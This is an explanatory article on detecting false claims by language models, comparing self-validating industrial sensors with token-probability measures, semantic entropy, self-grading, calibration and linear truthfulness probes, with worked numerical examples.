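# Reading a Language Model's Internal States to Detect Its Own False Claims

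## How instruments check themselves, and what can be read inside a language model

A language model is a computer program that writes text, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Its false statements are as fluent as its true ones, so the wording gives a reader little help in telling them apart. Engineers who build measuring instruments faced a similar problem long ago, because a meter with a broken part can keep displaying numbers that look normal. They solved it partly with self-diagnostics, which are signals from inside an instrument that indicate whether its current reading is reliable. Researchers have been looking for a comparable signal in language models, both in the probabilities a model assigns to its words and in the numbers it computes along the way.

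### When a reading changes

A sensor's reading can change because the quantity it measures changed or because the sensor failed, and it is often impossible to tell which from the reading alone. In the early 1990s, engineers at the University of Oxford demonstrated this problem with a Coriolis mass flow meter, an instrument common in chemical and food plants. The meter vibrates a tube while liquid runs through it. The moving liquid twists the tube slightly, which puts the vibrations at two points along it out of step. The meter calculates how many kilograms pass per second from the size of that mismatch.

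The engineers ran a steady flow of about 2.5 kg/s through the meter. When a fault developed, the reported flow rose, though the true flow had not changed. Someone looking only at the trace could just as well have concluded that the meter was working and the flow had increased.

In a plant the reading usually feeds a controller, which makes the problem worse. The engineers repeated the fault with a controller adjusting a valve to hold the flow at a set level. The reading jumped, the controller closed the valve a little, and after about half a minute the reading looked normal again, but the true flow had settled 6% below the target. If the meter overstates every flow by 6%, the controller closes the valve until the reading equals the target of 1.00, at which point the true flow is 1.00/1.06, or about 0.94. An operator who noticed the brief jump could reasonably have blamed a surge in the process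 or a valve slipping open. Either could leave much the same trace, but the controller would then have corrected the true flow.

The fault itself was mundane: the meter had lost the connection to its thermometer. The flow calculation needs the temperature, because it has roughly the form

flow = (K₁T + K₀) × φ × F

where T is the temperature, φ the mismatch between the two vibrations, F the frequency of vibration, and K₁ and K₀ are calibration constants. With the thermometer disconnected, T fell to about −110 °C within seconds and the wrong number went straight into the formula. A temperature of −110 °C would have given the fault away at once. But plants of that time typically took one number from each instrument, and for a flow meter that number was the flow or the density.

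### A value, an uncertainty and a flag

The Oxford group's remedy was to have the meter check itself and send more than one number. Henry and Duta (2004), in *Advances in Self-Validating Instrumentation*, give a plain account of the resulting design, the self-validating sensor. For each measurement it puts out:

- A value. Normally this is the ordinary reading. If the sensor has detected a fault, it is a corrected best estimate.
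- An uncertainty for that value. A value of 4.31 litres per second with an uncertainty of 0.05 means that the true flow lies between 4.26 and 4.36, with 95% confidence.
- A status flag that tells how the sensor arrived at the value. CLEAR means the normal calculation. BLURRED means that live data are still coming in but the sensor has corrected them for a fault. DAZZLED means that the live data are useless for the moment and the sensor is projecting from past readings. BLIND means the same, with evidence that the loss is permanent.

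When the thermometer failed, its electrical signal dropped faster than any real temperature could. The Oxford prototype, a commercial meter wired to a PC, was monitoring that signal, so it flagged the temperature as DAZZLED and replaced it with an estimate from earlier readings. A few seconds later the signal settled at a constant level characteristic of a lost connection, and the prototype changed the flag to BLIND. The uncertainty of the temperature rose from about 2 °C to 7 °C, but in the flow formula this raised the uncertainty of the mass flow only from 0.008 to 0.0095 kg/s. The flow reading was still good, and the prototype flagged it as BLURRED.

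This is also why a simple valid/invalid bit is not enough. A fault can ruin one measurement and barely affect another from the same instrument, and operators would generally rather have a degraded number than none. Henry and Duta's other example involves a more severe fault, in which air bubbles in the liquid throw the raw flow reading off by about 20%. Their meter detects the bubbles, corrects the reading, flags it BLURRED and raises the stated uncertainty from about 0.2% to about 2%. The corrected value tracks an independent estimate of the true flow well.

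In *Sensor validation in biomedical applications*, Leahy, Henry and Clarke (1997) proposed extending self-validation from flow meters to the pulse oximeter, the clip that measures blood oxygen through a fingertip. More recently, in *Flow measurement in high-temperature liquid metals and molten salts*, Her, Oh and colleagues (2026) point to self-validating sensors as a framework for reactors where engineers can rarely reach a meter to recalibrate it.

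### Checking the output and checking the inside

There are two places to look for a fault. One is the output signal, which software can search for spikes, an odd frequency, or a trace that has gone suspiciously flat. This doesn't require opening the instrument, but it does require some assumption about how the real process behaves. The check raises a false alarm if the process starts behaving differently, and it misses a fault that looks like an ordinary process change, as the climbing flow did.

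The alternative is to monitor the sensor's internal condition through quantities that depend little on what the sensor is measuring. In another laboratory trial, the Oxford engineers held the true flow constant and subjected the meter to an increasingly severe disturbance. The reported flow fell gradually, which in a working plant would look like a real drop in flow. Meanwhile, they used a dedicated hardware test to track a physical property of the meter that indicates whether its mechanics are working properly. The flow rate hardly affects this property, but even a mild fault pushed it outside its normal range. Because the test doesn't rely on a model of the plant, the same test should work for every meter of that type, wherever it is installed.

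A built-in self-test goes further by stimulating the sensor on purpose. Hantos, Flynn and Desmulliez (2020), in *Built-In Self-Test (BIST) Methods for MEMS*, trace the technique to integrated circuits in 1977 and to tiny mechanical sensors in 1989, when engineers applied it to the crash sensors of car airbags. The crash sensor contains a small free-standing mass that shifts when the car decelerates sharply. To test it, a circuit pulls on the mass with an electrostatic force that imitates an external acceleration, then compares the response with normal behaviour. One design needs less than 2 milliseconds. Hantos and colleagues call this a "detection only" strategy because the test signals a fault but does not act on it.

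None of these checks catches every fault. Oxford's Advanced Instrumentation Research Group, in *Sensor Fusion*, considers it reasonable to assume that a commercial self-validating sensor would detect between 90% and 99.9% of its own faults. Mazzoli, Alghisi and Ferrari (2024), in *Self-Diagnostic and Self-Compensation Methods for Resistive Displacement Sensors*, measured an accuracy within that range, 97.2%, for a position sensor, using one undamaged and one faulty unit. The Oxford group also warns that several sensors that give the same value may still all be wrong.

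### What a language model computes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of Australia is", it might give 0.80 to "Canberra", 0.15 to "Sydney" and 0.05 to all other tokens combined (these numbers are invented). A program then picks a token, usually by a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because of the random draw, the same question can get different answers on different tries. The token probability is the probability that the model gave to the token that was picked.

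A language model passes text through a stack of layers to produce probabilities. It first turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates these lists using the lists of earlier tokens, so the list for "Sydney" comes to depend on the words before it. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden activation. Models with billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) typically have dozens of layers and thousands of numbers in each list. A model with 32 layers produces 640 of these lists for a twenty-token answer.

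The model makes its prediction from the last layer. It converts the final list into one score z for each token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities by

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the vocabulary has three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Anything else the layers computed can be seen only by reading the model's internal states.

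Reading a model's internal states requires access that companies often don't give. When Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues ran the experiments for *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), OpenAI didn't provide GPT-4's token probabilities or hidden activations. For the methods that needed them, the researchers used models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. Most of what researchers know about internal signals of falsehood also comes from open-weight models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and it may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

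### Confabulation

A confabulation, which many papers call a "hallucination", is a fluent, false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model much larger than those just mentioned, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different title and a year, and all the titles and years were wrong.

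Kalai and colleagues argue that this isn't mysterious, because birthdays follow no pattern and a model can't work one out from the others. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they predict that a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong right after its first stage of training. Later training could teach it to abstain, but the usual benchmarks discourage this. They give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing a date at random scores higher on average than abstaining, even though the guess has only about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A guess such as "15 June" is also as specific as a date the model has seen a thousand times.

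The word "confabulation" comes from medicine, where it describes patients with brain damage who fill gaps in memory with false accounts and no intent to deceive. AI researchers have not settled on one meaning for it. Farquhar and colleagues use it only for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, on identical instructions. They exclude errors that a model repeats consistently because its training text contained them.

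Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define confabulation in almost the opposite way, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. They count a wrong answer as a confabulation only if the model never expresses uncertainty and no paraphrase of the question, change of instructions or change in how the program picks tokens ever produces the right answer. They would class the sotorasib error as a "semantic illusion" instead, because the right answer sometimes appears.

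The broad sense of "hallucination", any fluent falsehood presented as fact, covers all of these cases. It suits detection best, because a user about to rely on a false answer doesn't much care which kind it is. But the disagreement over definitions makes published results harder to compare, because two detectors with the same score may have been tested on rather different mixtures of mistakes. Kim and colleagues reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

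### Probes, and a way to score them

No one can tell by inspection which numbers in a hidden activation, if any, relate to truth. Researchers therefore train a small classifier, called a probe, on hidden activations to predict a property such as "this statement is true". Given the activation for a new statement, the probe returns a score without changing the model. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, used a probe as a point of comparison. It predicted from the model's final hidden activation whether the model had answered the question correctly.

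A detector gives each statement a score, and the usual measure of how well those scores separate false statements from true ones is the AUROC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* (Kallner, 2017) explains, for medical tests, that this area equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. For confabulations, it is the chance that the detector ranks a random false statement as more suspect than a random true one. Guessing gives a value of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

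A toy example makes this concrete. Suppose that a detector gives six statements the following suspicion scores (again invented):

| Statement | In fact | Suspicion score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fado is the national music of Spain | false | 0.9 |
| Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D | false | 0.7 |
| Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C | true | 0.6 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | false | 0.4 |
| Fado is the national music of Portugal | true | 0.3 |
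| Canberra is the capital of Australia | true | 0.1 |

Three false and three true statements make nine pairs. The false statement about Spain outscores all three true ones, and so does the false one about G12D. The false statement about Sydney outscores two of them and loses to the true statement about G12C. That is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 correctly ordered pairs out of 9, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. (A tie would count as half.)

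With thousands of statements, it is quicker to add up ranks, where rank 1 is the least suspect statement. The false statements here hold ranks 3, 5 and 6, which add up to 14. Subtracting the smallest total that three ranks could have, 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, leaves 8, as before. Kallner credits Hanley and McNeil with showing in 1982 that the area under the curve and this rank statistic are equivalent.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score in the table by ten would leave it at 0.89, although the claim about Spain would then score 0.09, which would no longer look alarming. The AUROC also doesn't determine where to set the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.5 catches two of the three falsehoods and a cut-off of 0.35 catches all three, and each flags one true statement by mistake. So the AUROC describes a detector's performance over a whole set of statements, whereas the flow meter's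 ±0.05 litres per second applies to the reading on display.

### The same two kinds of check on a model

Token probabilities correspond to checks on a sensor's output signal. The model outputs them along with the answer text, so anyone who receives them can look for signs of a problem without examining the model's internal states. Repeated answers can be checked in the same way. A model that gives three different birthdays for the same person on three attempts is like a sensor with an unsteady reading. The question, the answer text, the token probabilities and the repeated answers are all output-side information.

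Probes correspond to checks on an instrument's internal condition. Like the hardware test on the flow meter, a probe takes its data from inside, even when the output looks normal. The preparation is also similar. A manufacturer can induce known faults in test units and record the internal signals, and researchers feed a model statements they already know to be true or false. Evidence about models must settle how far the similarity holds, but it does indicate where an internal check would be useful. With the Oxford meter, an internal check was most needed when the controller had brought the reading back to normal but the flow was still 6% low. The counterpart in a language model is a false answer that the model gives with high token probability and repeats on every attempt.

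## Uncertainty in the model's word probabilities

Of the signals that can help detect a language model's errors, token probabilities require the least extra computation, because the model already calculates them to generate text. But a model spreads probability over different wordings as well as different facts, and it sometimes assigns nearly all of it to a false claim. Researchers have made good progress on separating uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about facts, but much less on detecting false claims to which the model assigns high probability.

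### Three numbers from one answer

Suppose that a model answers a question about Australia's capital with four tokens, "The capital is Canberra". Let pᵢ be the token probability of the i-th token and N the number of tokens. Three measures are common:

- The mean log-probability, (1/N) Σᵢ log pᵢ. It equals 0 if every token had a probability of 1, and it falls as the tokens become less likely. A mean of −0.05 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.95, as Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, points out.
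- The lowest token probability, minᵢ pᵢ, which picks out the weakest step in the answer.
- The next-token entropy, Hᵢ = −Σᵥ pᵢ(v) log pᵢ(v), where v runs over the whole vocabulary. It measures how widely the model spread its probability at step i, including over tokens that it didn't write.

With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the answer comes out like this:

| Token written | Other candidates | Token probability | Log-probability | Next-token entropy |
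| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | It (0.30), Canberra (0.20) | 0.50 | −0.69 | 1.03 |
| capital | answer (0.10) | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.33 |
| is | of (0.02) | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| Canberra | Sydney (0.15), Melbourne (0.05) | 0.80 | −0.22 | 0.61 |

The mean log-probability is −1.04/4 = −0.26, or about 0.77 per token. The lowest token probability is 0.50, and the average entropy is 0.52.

Taking the mean instead of the sum avoids penalizing long answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with length. Forty tokens at 0.95 each, for example, have a joint probability of only 13%. Farquhar and colleagues take the mean because it works reasonably well, but they concede that it has little theoretical justification. When the right answer is normally a word or two, a long answer may really be less certain, and taking the mean then removes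 useful evidence of that uncertainty.

The entropy also requires the probabilities of tokens that the model did not choose, which companies often withhold. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) could not compute it for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in *From Tokens to Semantics* because they received only one candidate per token. Having only one candidate can make errors harder to detect. On finance and law questions, where errors often involved an exact date or amount, keeping three candidates per token instead of one raised the AUROC of one of their token-based scores from 0.62 to 0.72.

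### Wording and fact

In the table, the model is least certain at the first step, where it chooses between "The", "It" and "Canberra", any of which could start a correct answer. The choice between "Canberra" and "Sydney" determines whether the answer is correct, but that step appears less uncertain by both the lowest probability and the entropy.

Averaging log-probabilities over tokens can rank a false answer above a true one. If the model had written only "Canberra", its mean log-probability would have been log 0.20 = −1.61. If it had written "The capital is Sydney", the mean would have been −0.68. The false sentence scores higher because three of its four tokens are easy to predict.

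Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem using whole answers. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over the strings is still 0.94, although the model now gives Paris a probability of 0.9. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers before calculating the entropy lowers it to 0.33, which much better reflects the model's uncertainty about the fact.

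### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy applies that correction to answers in free text. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in *Nature* in 2024. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, changing only the random seed.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, so is the other. A second language model judges this with the question in view, since "Paris" on its own entails nothing. Each new answer needs a comparison with just one member of each existing group.
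3. Work out the probability of each group and take the entropy over groups:

SE = −Σ_c P(c) log P(c)

The standard version computes P(c) by summing the length-normalized probabilities of the answers in group c, then rescaling so that the group probabilities sum to 1. A simpler version uses the share of samples in each group instead, so it requires only the text of the answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version works about as well.

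Take the question about the target of sotorasib, and suppose that of ten answers six mean KRAS G12C, three mean KRAS G12D and one names some other protein. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

SE = 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural. The six answers in the first group could all be phrased differently without changing the result. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and log 10, or about 2.30, if each had a different meaning.

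Every answer to the same question gets the same score, so a user who happened to receive the correct answer, G12C, would see the same 0.90 as one who received G12D. A high score indicates that the model's answer depends on chance, but it doesn't identify which of the answers is wrong.

The method's weak point is how it groups answers. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of their model's answers by hand and found that the entailment judgments were right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Even a defensible judgment can lead to a wrong result. When asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The second answer entails the first but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

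The early results were strong. Farquhar and colleagues tested six open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, from trivia to biomedicine and school mathematics. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations, against 0.691 for entropy without the grouping, and stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. The researchers made some questions harder by withholding the passages that accompany them, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had the passages.

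### Scores in newer comparisons

Semantic entropy has done much worse in some later tests. Pawar and colleagues computed it for four models on seven tasks, usually with ten samples per question. On GPT-5.4 its AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.62, and on several tasks it was no better than guessing. On Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.56.

Part of the drop probably comes from the grouping. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouped answers with similar enough lists, instead of testing for entailment. This method can easily put two answers that differ in one digit in the same group. When they dropped the groups and computed an entropy directly from the degrees of similarity, the AUROC on GPT-5.4 rose from 0.49 to 0.75 for summaries of financial texts and from 0.50 to 0.77 for reading handwritten cheques.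 *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, keeps the mutual entailment test and changes only the model that judges it, so two published scores for "semantic entropy" may come from rather different methods.

The tasks also differ. Five of the seven give the model a text or an image to work from, whereas the 2024 experiments tested recall. AmbigQA, a set of general-knowledge questions without a source text, is closer to the original conditions. Scores on it were somewhat better, from 0.50 on the Llama model to 0.71 on GPT-5.1. But its questions are ambiguous. For example, the number of jurors in a criminal trial may be 6, 7, 12 or 15 depending on the jurisdiction, so a model can vary its answer without making a mistake.

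Every signal of this kind may work poorly when the model answers from a source text. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors on RAGTruth, where a model answers from retrieved documents and human experts mark the claims that the documents don't support. All 22 scored between 0.43 and 0.57, including the ones that rely on repeated samples. When a model adds an unsupported detail to a summary, there is little reason to expect its samples to disagree the way they do when it invents a birthday.

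Token probabilities have performed better than the 2024 comparison would suggest. Pawar and colleagues averaged token-level uncertainty over the ten samples and added a term for how much the model's confidence varied between them. Only the second term was available for GPT-5.4, but it still beat standard semantic entropy on all seven tasks, with AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.81. Classifiers that combined token and meaning signals came first or tied for first in 11 of 26 pairings of model and task, more than any other approach, though they needed labelled examples from the same task. Most of the datasets had 200 questions or fewer and the leading methods' margins of error overlap, so I would not put much weight on the exact ranking. Overall, semantic entropy is a reasonable detector for questions that test recall, but 0.79 is too optimistic an estimate of its performance on the wider range of tasks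 people give models.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

A more direct approach is to have the model grade its own answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The model first answers a question. It then gets a new prompt containing the question, the proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". The score, called P(True), is the probability the model assigns to (A). This avoids the wording problem because the verdict is one short label, however long or oddly phrased the answer is.

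The models judged their own answers less well than answers that people had written. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually near 50% whether the answer was right or wrong. One likely reason is that a model generates answers it already finds plausible. Answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge.

Two changes to the prompt helped the model judge its own answers. Adding solved examples mostly brought its probabilities closer to how often the answers were actually right, and did less to help it rank right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the question considerably improved its judgment of short answers. For example, when the question is who was the third president of the United States, the prompt lists James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington as "brainstormed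 ideas", and then asks whether James Monroe is correct. Showing other attempts helped less with longer answers, such as computer programs and worked solutions to math problems.

When the prompt includes the other attempts, P(True) is also partly a consistency check, because the prompt shows that Jefferson came up twice. Farquhar and colleagues used this version, with up to twenty solved examples, and got an average AUROC of 0.698, well below semantic entropy's score on the same questions. However, P(True) seemed to improve with model size and might do better on models larger than those they tested.

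### Calibration, before and after post-training

A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often its answers are correct. For example, answers with a probability of 0.9 should be right 90% of the time. The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. Kadavath and colleagues compute it by sorting predictions into ten equal-sized bins by probability, finding the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share of correct predictions, and averaging the ten gaps.

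Calibration and AUROC measure different things. A model that assigns a probability of 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5.

Early results on multiple-choice questions were encouraging. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4's answers to medical licensing questions were right 93% of the time when it gave them an average probability of 0.96. Answers from its predecessor, GPT-3.5, with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. Multiple choice is the easy case, though, because each option has a single label and the model doesn't have to choose how to word its answer.

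Calibration can also change during training. A base model has only learned to predict text. Companies then give it further training, called post-training, to follow instructions and give answers that people like. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the standard reference for how post-training affects calibration. According to the summary in Calibration Ledger's *GPT-4 (OpenAI)*, the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice benchmarks, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly, made its calibration worse.

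Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same effect in Anthropic's models, and largely fixed it by dividing the model's scores z by a constant, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. With a temperature of 2.5, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The options stay in the same order, but the top one has a lower probability. One temperature worked for three different sets of questions.

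Newer measurements differ on how general the damage is. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured calibration over meanings, so a model is well calibrated if an answer expressed in 60% of its samples is right about 60% of the time. Base models were roughly calibrated in this sense, even those with 1 billion parameters or fewer. The paper also compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and a version trained on example responses were fairly well calibrated. A third version, further trained to favour preferred responses over rejected ones, was significantly worse calibrated.

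The proposed explanation is that the first two kinds of training, unlike preference training, use a "proper" loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Having the model reason step by step before it answers could also break the calibration.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite for Qwen3, another open-weight family. Its post-trained versions had lower calibration errors and higher AUROCs than the base versions, across model sizes and for all three ways of measuring confidence. Post-training covers many procedures, and these results suggest that the effect depends on which ones a company uses. Finding out whether a given chatbot's probabilities are inflated therefore requires testing that chatbot.

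Rescaling can't fully correct some inflated confidence scores. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) recorded how often OpenAI's models gave a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. GPT-4o did so on 22.7% of the questions and the smaller GPT-4o Mini on 45.7%. Rescaling can make the average confidence of those answers match their accuracy, but it gives them all the same new value, so it can't separate the wrong ones from the right ones.

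### Confident errors that repeat

*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) gives an example of the worst case for semantic entropy, in which a model repeats the same mistake in every sample. Asked "What is a third divided by a half?", the model divided 3 by 0.5 and answered 6 each time. The right answer is two-thirds. The semantic entropy was 0.0, the same as for a fact the model got right every time.

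A wrong answer with a high probability will usually also be repeated across samples, because the samples are drawn from the model's own probabilities. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.99, ten samples will all give that answer about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Drawing more samples only confirms that the model strongly favours the answer. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not address consistent errors of this kind.

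In tests by Pawar and colleagues, the share of confabulated answers whose samples all fell into a single group ranged from 39% on AmbigQA to 99% on the financial summaries. Standard semantic entropy is zero for all of these answers. Token probabilities helped detect some of them, but 21% to 56%, depending on the task, looked more certain than the typical correct answer whose samples also agreed. Multiplying the two lowest percentages, and then the two highest, suggests that both measures missed somewhere between 8% and 55% of the confabulations on a given task.

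The upper figures probably overstate repeated errors in the strict sense, because the coarse grouping would count "December 15, 2021" and "December 15, 2022" as agreement and mutual entailment would not. Labels are another source of error. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty* found that some apparent confabulations with low semantic entropy were correct answers that the dataset or the automatic grader had marked wrong.

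Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, might break up false agreement, but Pawar and colleagues got mixed results with it. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.2 improved the average AUROC of their combined classifiers from 0.63 to 0.71 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, but lowered it from 0.70 to 0.46 on AmbigQA.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters each of about 47,000 questions six times. On trivia questions, the models were right all six times for about 66% of the questions and never right for about 30%. On both of the study's datasets, the models gave a mix of right and wrong answers, as with sotorasib, to fewer than 6% of the questions. Semantic entropy can still detect errors on questions a model never gets right if its wrong answers differ from one try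 to the next.

Simhi and colleagues then took the questions that a model had answered correctly all six times and put an ordinary-looking instruction or request in front of them. Between 4% and 11% of the answers became wrong. For example, when told to be truthful and accurate, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. They set the cut-off for certainty where it best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors still counted as certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure.

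Post-training increased at least one model's certainty in its errors. About 20% of the errors by the base version of Mistral 7B had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the errors by the version trained to follow instructions had a probability of 0.9 or more. Gemma's certainty in its errors was as high with 27 billion parameters as with 9 billion.

When the preamble changed, confident errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict, so they were not random noise. For the base Mistral model, with certainty measured by token probability, the sets of questions that produced confident errors under two different preambles overlapped by 41% on average, against 14% for randomly chosen errors. Prompts that asked the models to reflect on their answers were even worse at catching these errors than methods based on the models' uncertainty.

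## How a truthfulness probe is built

Researchers hope probes can catch errors that aren't apparent from a model's output. Building a probe requires labelled examples and standard statistics. Interpreting its score is harder, because a probe that works on statements given to a model can fail on answers the model generates.

### From labelled statements to a score

An early and much-copied version comes from Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They went through five steps:

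1. Collect labelled statements. They used 6,084, about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science. For most topics they filled in templates from a table. "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and taking the value from another row gives a false statement, such as that hydrogen's atomic number is 34.
2. Run each statement through a frozen model, meaning one whose parameters stay as they are. They used two open-weight models from Meta, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B.
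3. Choose a layer and a token, and save the hidden activation found there. Both models have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Azaria and Mitchell took the last token of each statement and tried five layers, from the 16th to the 32nd.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts the labels from the saved activations. Theirs was a small neural network.
5. Score new statements. They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so the classifier could not succeed just by learning which cities are in which countries.

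At the best layer, the probe's average accuracy was 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama 2, compared with 50% for guessing. For Llama 2, it ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the models' training text contained more about cities. They also showed OPT a few labelled statements and had it label the next one, and it was right only 54% of the time. The probe therefore extracted information from OPT's activations that this kind of prompting did not.

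### Two ways to find a truth direction

Most later researchers replaced the neural network with a linear probe. It gives each of the d numbers in an activation x a weight, and adds up the products:

s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The weights w define the truth direction, and b sets the cut-off. A statement with s above zero counts as true.

Logistic regression is the usual way to find the weights. It turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and then picks the w and b that minimize

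L = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The sum is large when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong label. The last term, called regularization, penalizes large weights. Without it, a probe with 4,096 weights and a few thousand examples can fit accidents of the training set.

Difference of means is simpler and needs no optimization. It averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

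θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The score is then θ·x, after centring the data so that the overall average is zero.

The two methods can disagree even on four points. Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that four statements produced these (invented) values:

| Statement | In fact | Activation | Difference-of-means score | Logistic-regression score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | true | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
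| Sydney is the capital of Australia | false | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| Fado is the national music of Portugal | true | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| Fado is the national music of Spain | false | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so θ = (2, 0). With a cut-off at zero, difference of means labels the Sydney statement true and the Portugal statement false. It gets two of four right, and its AUROC is 0.75.

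Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which correctly separates all four statements. With w = (1, −1) and b = 0, the true statements get a probability of 0.73 and the false ones 0.27. With w = (3, −3), these become 0.95 and 0.05, which makes the sum in L smaller. Without the penalty on large weights, the weights would grow without limit.

In both pairs, going from the false statement to the true one adds (2, 0) to the activation. Difference of means recovers this change exactly. But changing the subject from fado to Australia adds (4, 4), which outweighs it. Logistic regression subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the effect of the subject. It therefore separates true statements from false ones better, but its weights don't point in the (2, 0) direction.

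Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe this trade-off and propose a correction that combines the two. It scores a statement by θᵀΣ⁻¹x, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their class averages, which shows how the activations vary together among statements with the same truth value. In the example, every entry of Σ is 4, so Σ has no inverse. Adding 0.1 to its two diagonal entries makes it invertible and gives weights proportional to (4.1, −4), almost the direction that logistic regression found. Marks and Tegmark use the correction only when the training and test statements come from the same dataset.

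They also tested how much each direction affects the model's own verdicts. They added a probe's direction to Llama 2's activations while it labeled translations such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" as TRUE or FALSE. With probes trained on statements about cities, the logistic-regression direction moved the 13-billion-parameter model's verdicts on false statements 13% of the way to its usual verdicts on true ones, while the difference-of-means direction moved them 77% of the way. In the 70-billion-parameter model the gap nearly disappeared, at 55% and 58% respectively.

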